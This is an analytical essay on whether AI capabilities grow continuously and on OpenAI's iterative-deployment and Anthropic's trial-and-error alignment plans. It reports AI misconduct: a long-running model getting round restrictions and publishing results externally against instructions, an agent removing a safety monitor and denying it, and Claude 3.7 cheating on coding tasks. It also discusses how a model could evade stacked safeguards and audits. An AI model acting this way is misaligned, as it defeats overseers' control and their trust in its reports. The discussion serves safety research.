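Attempts to predict what larger models will be able to do provide more direct evidence. David Owen extrapolated models' overall scores on two collections of tests, BIG-Bench and MMLU, through a tenfold increase in computation. Shah and colleagues report that his predictions were off by as much as 20 percentage points. Samir Gadre and colleagues came much closer, forecasting a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one point using a twentieth of that model's computation.

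Yangjun Ruan and colleagues looked for common factors in many model families' scores on eight standard benchmarks. Three factors explained the scores well. The most important, which they interpret as something like general competence, rose smoothly as computation increased by five orders of magnitude.

These studies are good evidence against a broad jump in capabilities, but their precision varies widely. If a forecast of 50% may be wrong by 20 points, the model could pass anywhere from 30% to 70% of the tests. Averages can also hide large changes in single skills. Owen found that performance on individual tasks was often unpredictable even when the overall score was predictable.

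### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues gave the name *emergent abilities* to skills that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Researchers have reported many such abilities, but on most of the tasks the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% and found only a few, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest for problems that larger models get wrong. Both of these jumps followed a roughly tenfold increase in training computation, which developers rarely make in one step.

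Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Most apparent cases in BIG-Bench used either multiple-choice accuracy or exact match, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a model must get all ten words of an answer right, and gets each word right 80% of the time, it will produce a perfect answer in 11% of attempts. At 90% per word it will do so in 35% of attempts, and at 99% in 90%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. When Schaeffer's team used measures that give partial credit, most of the curves became smoother and easier to predict. Ruan's team added that some jumps appear only because researchers tested about five models spread over a very wide range of computation. Using a different method, Ruan's team could predict abilities that Wei's team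 had called emergent.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of this defence. People usually care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a program works, and it may be impossible to predict these from a smoother measure. They write that the focus on smooth measures may be hindsight bias, since researchers choose them only after seeing the jump. This matters because a safety team has to know in advance which measure will warn it about an ability that no model yet has. More samples can help, because a short test would miss an ability that a model shows only once in ten thousand attempts, but Shah and colleagues do not regard the problem as solved.

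They mention another gap in the evidence. Academic studies of emergence usually change only a model's size, whereas developers also improve the tools and prompts, often at little cost. GLM-5.1, for example, gained 13 points without any change to its weights. If users discovered a much better technique for a model already on the market, its abilities could rise everywhere at once with almost no change in inputs, and without new training or safety tests.

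### Thresholds

I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked on early computers, speculated in 1959 that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was near some critical size. The world would then go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. Shah and colleagues find this kind of argument for a future jump the most compelling. For instance, a model's reasoning might become coherent enough to unlock many abilities together.

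Chain of thought is a partial precedent for a large jump, because asking a model to write out its steps helps only if the model is above a certain size. The authors reply that this threshold is just the point at which one smooth curve crosses another, since average performance with chain of thought also rises gradually. They add that other technologies have thresholds too, but jumps have been rare. The reply is reasonable for averages but weaker for an ability on which many others depend, such as keeping a long piece of work on track. The historical comparison is also limited, because few of the technologies in it could have taken over their own development.

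A recent disclosure by OpenAI may be an example. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers track how well their models predict text after pretraining. The measure, log-perplexity, is the error L in the scaling laws, and lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

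The error fell by less than a quarter over that range, yet the later models did something the earlier ones could not. The scoring effect that Schaeffer described may partly explain this, since one wrong step invalidates a proof. For mathematicians, the change was abrupt either way. Pachocki named 0.76 after a model had reached it, but he also expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. That forecast will be a better test of whether a smooth measure can be used to predict an abrupt effect.

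### What measured progress shows

Since Google DeepMind published its plan, AI has improved faster than before on most broad measures. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated a rise from about 8 points a year to about 15. The exact date means little because Epoch AI looked for a single break, and it notes that real accelerations may be more gradual.

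Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, testing how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures. Two straight lines described these three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks in which models have only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that accelerated mostly concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

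The closest thing to a jump in these data is the higher starting point of the reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on the index in September 2024, when the previous best was 130, so one release brought about a year's progress at the old rate. This jump was probably tolerable under the plan's three conditions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, scored slightly higher five months later, and the gains were uneven across skills. After the full o1 model in December 2024, no new record up to June 2026 exceeded the previous one by more than about three points, which is within the usual margin of error.

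The pace since then looks faster again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, a rise at about twice the rate of the previous trend. This comparison is tentative because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models, which can move old scores by a few points. GPT-4, for example, scores 126 in one version of the data and 122 in the version that Globaia charts.

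Task length shows a similar trend. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, estimates a *time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR first found that this doubled about every seven months. For models released in 2024 and 2025, *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. By April 2026 the horizon had reached about 17 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this series can no longer show clearly whether progress is speeding up.

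The most dramatic rise in scores was on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics run by Epoch AI. When Tier 4, its hardest level, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier. The rise took 14 months and a long series of releases, so the two scores do not show how much any single model contributed. Percentages also make such a change look more sudden than it is. As a model's ability rises steadily past the difficulty of a set of questions, its score stays near zero, climbs quickly and then levels off near 100%.

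The index, the time horizon and the FrontierMath scores all show progress over time, so none of them tests continuity as Shah and colleagues define it, which is relative to inputs. Faster progress per year is compatible with the assumption if inputs also grew faster, and there could be a jump despite steady progress per year if input growth slowed. The trends are still useful for judging how much warning a safety team would have had, which for FrontierMath is about a year.

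### Whether outsiders can test the assumption

A proper test of the assumption would compare capabilities with computation, data and research effort. For several years, outsiders have had good figures for capabilities, rough estimates of computation and almost no information about research effort.

OpenAI's models have recently begun to improve faster at predicting the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines 13 of them, all measured on the same sample of that code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. If OpenAI had suddenly increased its computation enough to explain this, the assumption of continuity would still hold. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR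 researcher who thinks that a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research consists of getting more out of each unit of computation. According to the summary by overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027.

It is unclear how to classify gains in efficiency. When Shah and colleagues defend the continuation of today's methods, they count algorithmic efficiency as an input, which would make faster gains in it unremarkable. But when they define continuity, they list the inputs as computation, data and research effort. By that definition, a burst of discoveries would count as a jump if it came from an ordinary amount of research, but not if it came from a much larger amount. Unless someone measures research effort, a defender of the assumption can explain any acceleration afterwards by saying that effort increased.

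METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to measure the acceleration of AI R&D. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), which summarises the results, reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the analysis, and including other companies' models reduces the figure to 1.4. The team is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

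Capabilities at Anthropic have therefore sped up relative to computation, but they may not have sped up relative to all inputs, because AI models now do much of the research. Anthropic rates how much of the work of building its models Claude does, and according to Globaia, the share that Claude leads rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These results fit the acceleration that the plan allows for, but they do not show whether r is above 1. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put METR's finding into its own model. In that model, a one-time speed-up that lasted would bring about two years of progress in 2027, at the earlier rate of progress, while a self-reinforcing loop would bring four or five. Both interpretations fit the data equally well.

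Developers have begun to publish more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the work AI does, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computation. On 4 December 2026 the company also released its record of pretraining error. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "Labs rarely share this kind of data" and that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that has driven much of the progress since 2024.

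Outsiders still have too little information to check the assumption. Neither company's curve includes the computation and research effort behind each model, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could speed up other AI developers. Any developer that wanted to prove continuity in public would face the same problem, since a precise account of its inputs and results would also show competitors which of its methods worked.

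## OpenAI's plan to learn from each released system

Outsiders cannot yet check whether AI capabilities grow smoothly relative to inputs, but OpenAI's approach to safety depends on a similar assumption. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Under this approach, which it calls *iterative deployment*, the company releases a system, watches what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next one.

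### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI once saw AGI as a single moment, but its argument starts from its current view that AGI is one point in a series of systems. If AGI arrived in one jump, developers would learn little from the systems built before it about those built after it. They could only rehearse, by treating each weak system with far more caution than it seemed to need. OpenAI says it did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first held back.

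If progress comes in smaller steps, today's system is similar enough to the next one that a company can learn about the next one by studying it, but a company that keeps its models in the laboratory misses much of that evidence. OpenAI also wants releases to give society time to adapt. It concludes that when progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It thinks people disagreed about the release of ChatGPT because those who expected a jump saw it as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

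A developer can learn things from releasing a model that it can't learn from testing, partly because of scale. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it, but it will happen about 100 times a day in a product that handles 100 million daily conversations. Users also try things that no tester thought of.

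OpenAI wants to start work on a risk before it harms anyone, and to look for dangerous behaviour in secure test environments. If a future model's risks outweigh its benefits, OpenAI may run it only in a constrained environment, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the model has developed instead of the model itself.

### What has to be true for it to work

For OpenAI's plan to work, a dangerous tendency must show up in some model before any model is strong enough to do enormous damage with it. People have to notice the failure and be able to recover from it. What they learn must still apply to the next model, and they need time to use it before that model arrives.

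Continuity helps with all of this but doesn't guarantee it, and time could still run short if AI speeds up AI research. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes a related doubt from Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Trager thought iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and change little from one to the next, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would change so little.

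Deployment gives a developer plenty of evidence about common, visible failures but much less about hidden ones, or about those that become possible only later. The AI in Karnofsky's example, which learns to cheat only where nobody will catch it, would look well behaved in use, so its release would produce reassuring data. Developers also can't observe what a model would do with abilities or access that it doesn't have.

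OpenAI warns against assuming that current training will produce aligned models by default, and calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future systems. Its plan depends on today's methods continuing, as well as on continuity, because a new training method would make the accumulated experience less relevant. OpenAI offers no way to judge how much less relevant it would be. At the time, OpenAI was already adjusting to reasoning models, which it called a new paradigm.

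### The 2023 version of the plan

OpenAI had made a large part of this argument two years earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). That paper already described the first AGI as a point along a continuum and proposed releasing successively more powerful systems, so the change of mind OpenAI reported in 2025 was not recent. But in 2023 OpenAI treated a gradual transition partly as something that releases would help bring about. If a company built a series of better models in secret and released only the last one, the public would see a sudden jump even if progress inside the company had been smooth.

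The earlier post was also more explicit about limits. OpenAI expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly, thought a slower transition would be easier to make safe, and said that leading developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. OpenAI said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. The 2025 statement also recognizes that risks could be unacceptable, but it proposes more mitigation and narrower kinds of release, and does not mention slowing down.

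### The dispute over GPT-2

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI in 2019 and helped decide how to release GPT-2. OpenAI first withheld the full model and its source code, citing possible misuse, and gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration. It later released a partial version and, months after that, the full model. Many academics thought the warnings were exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

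Brundage praised most of the 2025 statement but rejected its use of GPT-2 as an example of the old way of thinking. He said OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each stage, which was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He also said none of this rested on a belief that AGI would arrive discontinuously. Nolan reports that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

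Brundage seems to be right about the history. OpenAI now recommends releasing a model in stages and learning from each stage. Mowshowitz defends the staged release of GPT-2 in a similar way in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, when nobody knew what people would do with it and OpenAI could not have taken it back. The fears turned out to be unfounded, but he points out that this is hindsight. He also quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's page, where the company wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2. OpenAI has since changed this to "initially didn't release", which acknowledges the staged release, but it still attributes the caution to a belief in discontinuity.

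Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the passage made concerns look alarmist, so that people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to act on them, and without it the company would "just keep shipping". The best reply is in the same document, where OpenAI commits to act "before risks fully materialize", even on risks that are far from deployment and have not yet caused harm. That is a good answer about when to begin work on a safeguard, but it does not settle how much evidence should stop a release. OpenAI leaves that to its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

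### Errors that nobody can undo

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, published a more basic objection, *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. The writer first asks what OpenAI means by "continuous". Forecasters usually mean that progress follows the trend extrapolated from past data. But OpenAI also expects a transformation to start within a few years, leading to a world that will probably differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s. The writer argues that if this is the trend, being able to predict it does not make it safe.

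OpenAI treats uncertainty as a reason to learn by building and releasing systems. The MIRI writer's central objection is that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. The writer argues that scientists have no duty to run an experiment they expect to be fatal, and that they can reason from evidence they already have, such as the power humans gained over less intelligent species.

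OpenAI also hopes that more capable AI will help to align superintelligence, though it admits that this is "not yet proven". The MIRI writer objects that an AI able to solve that problem might already be able to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how capable an AI must be to do either, or how far apart the two thresholds are, and OpenAI's strategy is lethal if it misjudges them. The writer therefore wants OpenAI to prove its assumptions before it relies on them.

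OpenAI's best reply is in its 2023 post, which proposed releasing less powerful versions to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. A developer that has operated a long series of weaker systems will know more about the first really dangerous one than a developer that has operated none. Waiting is also risky if less careful companies carry on, which was the dilemma in Karnofsky's Magma scenario. The MIRI writer answers that the leading companies should all stop racing, and OpenAI's 2023 remarks about slowing down together partly supported this.

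Still, even with practice, developers will face a first occasion when an error would be irrecoverable, and all the evidence about that occasion will come from systems that could not have done so much damage. Much depends on whether safety improves faster than the danger grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first release has a 1% chance of causing an irrecoverable disaster. If learning halves the chance with each further release, the total risk over five releases is about 2%. If growing capability doubles it each time instead, the total is about 28%. Several safe releases would be little evidence of which case is real, because even in the worse one there is a 93% chance that the first three releases cause no such disaster. Developers would need to find out why each model behaved well, or how close it came to behaving badly.

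### Mowshowitz on when to stop

Mowshowitz is more sympathetic. He thinks the statement is strong if one grants its assumptions, and he supports iterative deployment at present, with proper precautions. He disagrees with three assumptions he finds in the statement: that AI will remain a tool under human direction, that basic features of economic life such as private property will survive, and that there will be no abrupt changes between models.

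The first is his main disagreement. He expects companies to remove people from decisions as soon as those people stop adding anything, because competitors that do so will be more efficient. OpenAI responds by making human control a design goal, with remote monitoring, secure containment and reliable ways to shut a system down. Those measures might let a developer keep control, but they don't remove the commercial reasons to give it up. Iterative deployment would be poor at catching this problem, because if every release takes over a few more decisions and makes them well, there is no failure to learn from.

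Mowshowitz lists several OpenAI systems that he thinks may already qualify as abrupt changes, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1. He is more concerned about a future model capable enough both to defeat its safeguards and to do much more harm. OpenAI's principle of "defense in depth", under which several safeguards would all have to fail before an accident happened, may then offer less protection than it appears to. If four safeguards each miss one attempt in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past them all. But if whatever lets a model past one safeguard also lets it past the others, the figure is nearer one in ten. OpenAI says that its safeguards have different strengths and gaps and that it tests them both separately and together. These tests are useful, but they measure how well the safeguards work against current models.

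Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI judges the release of ChatGPT too narrowly. He thinks the release mainly set off a surge of interest in language models and spending on them, and brought OpenAI a great deal of new capital. If he is right, releasing a system to learn from it can also bring the next one sooner and leave less time to apply the lessons.

He thinks iterative deployment can work very well, but only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He distinguishes open deployment, to the public, from closed deployment, to a restricted group, where a developer can take more risks because it has better options if something goes wrong. He suspects that OpenAI releases models mainly for business reasons, which for now coincide with the safety reasons. The policy would therefore be tested if the evidence showed that OpenAI should stop using something valuable.

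### The long-running model of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes such a case. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company then gave some of its staff access to the model and monitored its behavior.

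The model's persistence was useful but also caused problems. When earlier models met a restriction in their working environment, they would stop and go back to the user. This one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around the restriction. In one case it published its results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only inside the company. In another, it got past a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable on their own.

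OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour because the company had designed them for models that worked on shorter tasks. A model that stops after a few minutes never reaches the point where it might try to get round a restriction. Many of the safeguards had a similar gap because they checked each action separately and could not detect where a long sequence of actions was leading.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

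- It turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations.
- It trained the model further, partly to remember its instructions over long tasks, which models had been doing less well as tasks grew longer.
- It built a monitor that follows the whole course of the work and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the model had done.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

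OpenAI concludes that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer has to combine testing with limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause. Much of this is convincing, because the failures appeared before the company expanded access, the damage was small, and OpenAI stopped using a valuable model while it made changes. Mowshowitz had asked for this kind of stop, although this one was temporary.

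The same facts can also be read as evidence that experience with earlier models had not prepared OpenAI for this one. A single new trait, persistence, was enough for the model to get past tests and controls that had worked before. It got past more than one kind of control, as Mowshowitz's argument about related failures would predict. The harm was small largely because of the task the model happened to be doing. If the task had been more dangerous, the same persistence could have led to serious damage before anyone paused the model. OpenAI warns that as tasks become longer and more complex, the failures that evaluations miss "may carry greater consequences".

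Even in the harmless case, OpenAI could not undo the publication. The published result was an improved method for a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it. One of the six came from an Anthropic model.

The replay is limited evidence that the lessons will apply to the next model. OpenAI tested the same model in situations where it had already failed, and the model may not have attempted the same thing the second time. The result suggests that OpenAI reduced known problems, but not that its evaluations will catch new problems in the next model. The trial was also a closed deployment, so it is much stronger evidence for careful internal use before release than for learning from public use.

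OpenAI also restored access while the model still took some minor unwanted actions. A commenter on a forum copy of *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* had anticipated this possibility. They read the 2025 statement's passage on constrained environments and trusted users as OpenAI reserving the right to keep using misaligned models internally, which they thought might be workable but risky. If the restrictions hold, this use gives OpenAI information it could not get otherwise. But if the model can escape the restrictions, internal use is no longer automatically the safe stage.

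In September, OpenAI published six more cases of agents misbehaving, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). ABC News covered the same six reports in *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). In October, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). These disclosures let other developers learn from the failures too, which is an intended benefit of iterative deployment. They also make it harder to regard the July episode as a problem that OpenAI found once and fixed.

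### The revised Model Spec

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The revision keeps the premise of learning from each system but, because it is about conduct, does not repeat the argument for continuous progress. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. The company intends to keep improving the models and the Spec as it learns from research, real-world use and feedback, and Constantin notes that it has asked the public where they disagree.

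OpenAI's reason for the revision is close to the lesson it drew in July, that nobody can write a test for every situation. The same is true of instructions, and models now take more consequential actions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

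Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. He welcomes a new section saying that the model should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and report signs of misalignment. In the revision, OpenAI also tells the model not to get around restrictions indirectly, and to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a test. Iterative deployment depends on this behavior, because a developer can apply what it learns from a system in use only if the system lets people correct it. For now these rules are goals, and OpenAI is still testing new ways to train models to follow them.

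## Anthropic researchers' plan to align early AGI by trial and error

OpenAI expects to learn a lot from models it has already released. Sam Bowman of Anthropic wants developers to learn more before release, while they are still training a model and can retrain it. His essay *The Checklist* (2024) sets out what a company like Anthropic must get done before AI becomes far more capable than people. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), he describes how a company could align its first expert-level models without understanding alignment well enough to get it right the first time.

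### The Checklist

Bowman lists seven assumptions. The first two are that transformative AI, meaning AI that can replace people in any remote job, is possible, and that AI can go well beyond that level. If transformative AI is possible, it will probably arrive this decade, in a setting "not wildly different from today". It could then speed up AI research so much that substantially superhuman systems follow within a few months or years. Powerful AI could be extremely destructive if developers deploy it carelessly. Many of these systems will be able to pursue large real-world goals for long stretches more or less on their own. Aligning them will take real effort, and more of it as they become more powerful.

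None of these assumptions concerns the methods developers will use. Bowman mentions a paradigm shift only as something Anthropic might miss. He lists it with running short of computation and botching a major pretraining run, as mishaps that would make the company fall behind its competitors and lose most of its opportunity to contribute to safety. He does not discuss whether a shift would also make existing safety work less useful. Yet several of the main technical tasks on his list, such as improving feedback for fine-tuning and inspecting what happens inside a network, start from today's models, so a company that adopted a new method promptly could still have to redo much of that work.

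Bowman divides the tasks into three chapters, according to how capable the company's best models are. The first, "Preparation", lasts until transformative AI arrives, and he considered 2024 part of it. Anthropic's top priority in this period is perhaps to stay close to the frontier, as far as safety allows. It must also learn to train early transformative AI well enough that the AI can do research without seriously misbehaving. The training need not be perfect, because nobody will yet trust these systems with the highest-stakes decisions, and the company is fairly likely to catch bad behaviour before it causes a global catastrophe. In case training fails, the company should build outside safeguards that would work even against a model that was trying to do harm. It should also prepare to pause development if it can't make the systems safe.

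In the second chapter, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", the best models roughly match human experts, and people can still broadly follow what they do. Automated researchers help work out how to align much more capable systems. Bowman writes that by the end of this chapter, developers must have "fully, perfectly" solved the core problems of alignment or some related problem, such as making an AI that reliably accepts correction. He lists no tasks for the third chapter, when models are broadly superhuman. A company that had not succeeded by then probably could not recover from a major error, and AI systems would do any remaining research better than people.

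This order works only if danger rises with capability in a fairly predictable way, and Bowman admits that his structure "bakes in" that assumption. He assumes that the first transformative AI will pose risks at the fourth safety level in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first substantially superhuman AI at the fifth, but says that this isn't guaranteed. He takes the list of goals more seriously than its division into chapters.

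Bowman's assumption goes further than the approximate continuity in Google DeepMind's plan. Continuity means that capabilities keep pace with inputs, but he also assumes that danger keeps pace with capabilities. Danger could grow faster than capabilities if a new training method produced models that were no more capable than the old ones but much more inclined to deceive their developers.

### Objections to the Checklist

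In the comments on the Checklist, one reader doubted that there would be a second chapter in which AI does research at a human level without setting off an explosion of progress. By Bowman's definition, transformative AI can replace people in AI research, so this reader expected it to speed up that research at least tenfold and perhaps thirtyfold. An explosion would then already be under way, although it might still take a few years, or much longer if algorithms stopped improving. Another reader, who said they had no expertise in AI, pointed out that a system that reasoned as well as a person, but far faster and with far more knowledge, would already be superhuman in many respects.

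If they are right, the period in which AI helps with safety research could be short and hectic. That research would speed up too, but people would have less time to check it, and checking matters most when AI systems that may be misaligned are doing the research.

The first commenter also objected to the plan's endpoint. They read it as a proposal to solve alignment perfectly and then hand the big decisions to governments, and they saw no concrete research likely to produce a perfect solution. They preferred to stop at AI about as capable as top human experts, make it trustworthy enough to take over research and difficult judgements, and wait perhaps five years or more before building anything much more capable. Another participant doubted that the US government would or could enforce such a halt worldwide. This alternative relies much more on political action than Bowman's plan does, though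 it requires less progress in alignment research.

Zvi Mowshowitz compared the Checklist to the business plan of the underpants gnomes, *South Park* characters who know their first step and that the last one is profit, but not what comes in between. He agreed that Anthropic would be in a vastly better position if it did everything on the list. But he objected that Bowman treats alignment as a job that careful people can complete by working through their tasks, when nobody knows what all the steps are. One reader replied that prototypes of automated AI researchers already existed. Others answered that success with weak systems is little evidence about aligning a superintelligence. Since then, AI has taken over a substantial share of the research at Anthropic, so there is no longer much doubt that it can do the work. It is still unclear whether people can trust its answers on alignment.

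Bowman defines alignment as developers being able to steer their systems confidently. One commenter objected to this goal, asking why anyone should expect the developers, or a government that could coerce them, to steer in a good direction. Bowman hopes that by the third chapter the company can hand the biggest decisions to institutions with democratic legitimacy and the wisdom to use it. He acknowledges that some of these institutions may not exist yet, and he gives few details of how anyone would create them.

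### Training, checking and training again

*Putting up Bumpers* takes its name from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The developer doesn't have to aim well if it can detect that a model has gone wrong and correct it. Bowman writes about "early AGI", a system with the abilities of a human expert in at least some key fields, and proposes seven steps:

1. Start with a pretrained model.
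2. Fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest, using present-day methods such as ratings from people and from other models.
3. Audit it for misalignment at several points during this process, using many methods in parallel.
4. If an audit finds a warning sign, quickly look for the approximate cause.
5. Go back as far as necessary in the fine-tuning and try again, using what the audit revealed.
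6. Repeat until the model appears well aligned. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, change the plan and explain as well as possible why alignment seems out of reach.
7. Release the model gradually, inside and outside the company, and keep monitoring it. Go back to step 4 if a serious warning sign appears.

The audits include attempts to provoke bad behaviour, inspection of the network's internal activity, and prompts that take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. Bowman expects about half a dozen such checks, each built to a high standard, to detect any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early AGI, though he doesn't think any one of them would be reliable enough alone. His expectation depends on the checks failing independently, and OpenAI's long-running model showed that a trait that defeats one safeguard may defeat others.

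To escape every check, a model would have to act harmfully without revealing its intention in its internal activity or written reasoning. It would have to tell real opportunities to cause harm from artificial tests, while people regularly spot-checked its work. If recent trends in model design continued, it would also have to do all this with little more hidden reasoning than today's models can do.

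When a check finds a problem, the developers might read training logs, compare versions of the model from different stages of training, or run small experiments. They need to understand the problem well enough to fix its cause instead of hiding the symptom, but they don't need a full theory of what went wrong. Sometimes the fix is to redesign the reward for one automatically graded task or remove some badly labelled data.

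Anthropic has used the loop on real models. While training Claude 3.7, it found the model cheating on programming tasks and adjusted the fine-tuning to reduce this. In another case, which Bowman described on social media, a problem persisted even after fairly substantial safety training. A colleague noticed that the team seemed to have left out a dataset it had prepared, named "sysprompt_harmful". (A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.) The cause was at least partly a typo in a configuration file.

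Both cases support the claim that misalignment often has ordinary causes that developers can find. They were also relatively easy, because the models didn't try to hide what they were doing. Anthropic stopped working on the problem in Claude 3.7 while the model still took shortcuts in its code. Users of the released model found these frustrating, but Anthropic had judged it worth releasing on balance.

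### Why Bowman expects the loop to work

The plan has two hypotheses, and Bowman is not certain of either. The first is that after a reasonably small number of attempts, the loop will fairly probably produce a model in which the checks find no warning signs. The second is that such a model is very likely to be aligned in the sense that matters.

He prefers this approach partly because he thinks time is short. In 2025 he thought models able to automate much of AI research were plausibly only a couple of years away, while a thorough science of alignment could take many years to develop. He thinks developers' understanding will probably resemble that of today's machine-learning engineering, although they would like it to resemble that of aerospace engineering. The drawback of this approach is that developers largely give up on strong, principled arguments that a model is safe.

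Whether trial and error can align early AGI depends heavily on whether methods like today's will still work. Bowman sees few or no deep limitations that would stop present systems, in principle, from working as human-level researchers. He therefore expects future systems to differ from them more in degree than in kind, and thinks that basically similar methods could align them about as well. Nearcasting rests on the same assumption. The methods could fail even if abilities grow only by degrees, because a model's behaviour could change more abruptly, for instance once it can reliably recognise a test.

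Bowman also points out that Anthropic had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is fair evidence that common failures are detectable but, like OpenAI's evidence from released models, weaker evidence about well-hidden ones. Bowman acknowledges that researchers have also shown that some ways of using standard training methods produce models that try to subvert human control.

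The plan overlaps with AI control, a research programme that tries to develop safeguards strong enough to make a model safe to use even if it is thoroughly misaligned. Bowman wants many of the same safeguards but would choose them based on evidence of how well aligned the model is. Control depends less on training going well. The commenter who questioned the Checklist's second chapter expected control to be the main hope for the first transformative AI, if that AI comes soon.

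### How much a clean audit proves

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two hypotheses can be. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a share p of a developer's attempts produce a misaligned model, that the checks miss a share m of those, and that they never raise a false alarm. Then a share pm of all attempts are misaligned and pass, while a share 1 − p are aligned and pass. The probability that a model which passes is misaligned is therefore

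pm / (pm + 1 − p)

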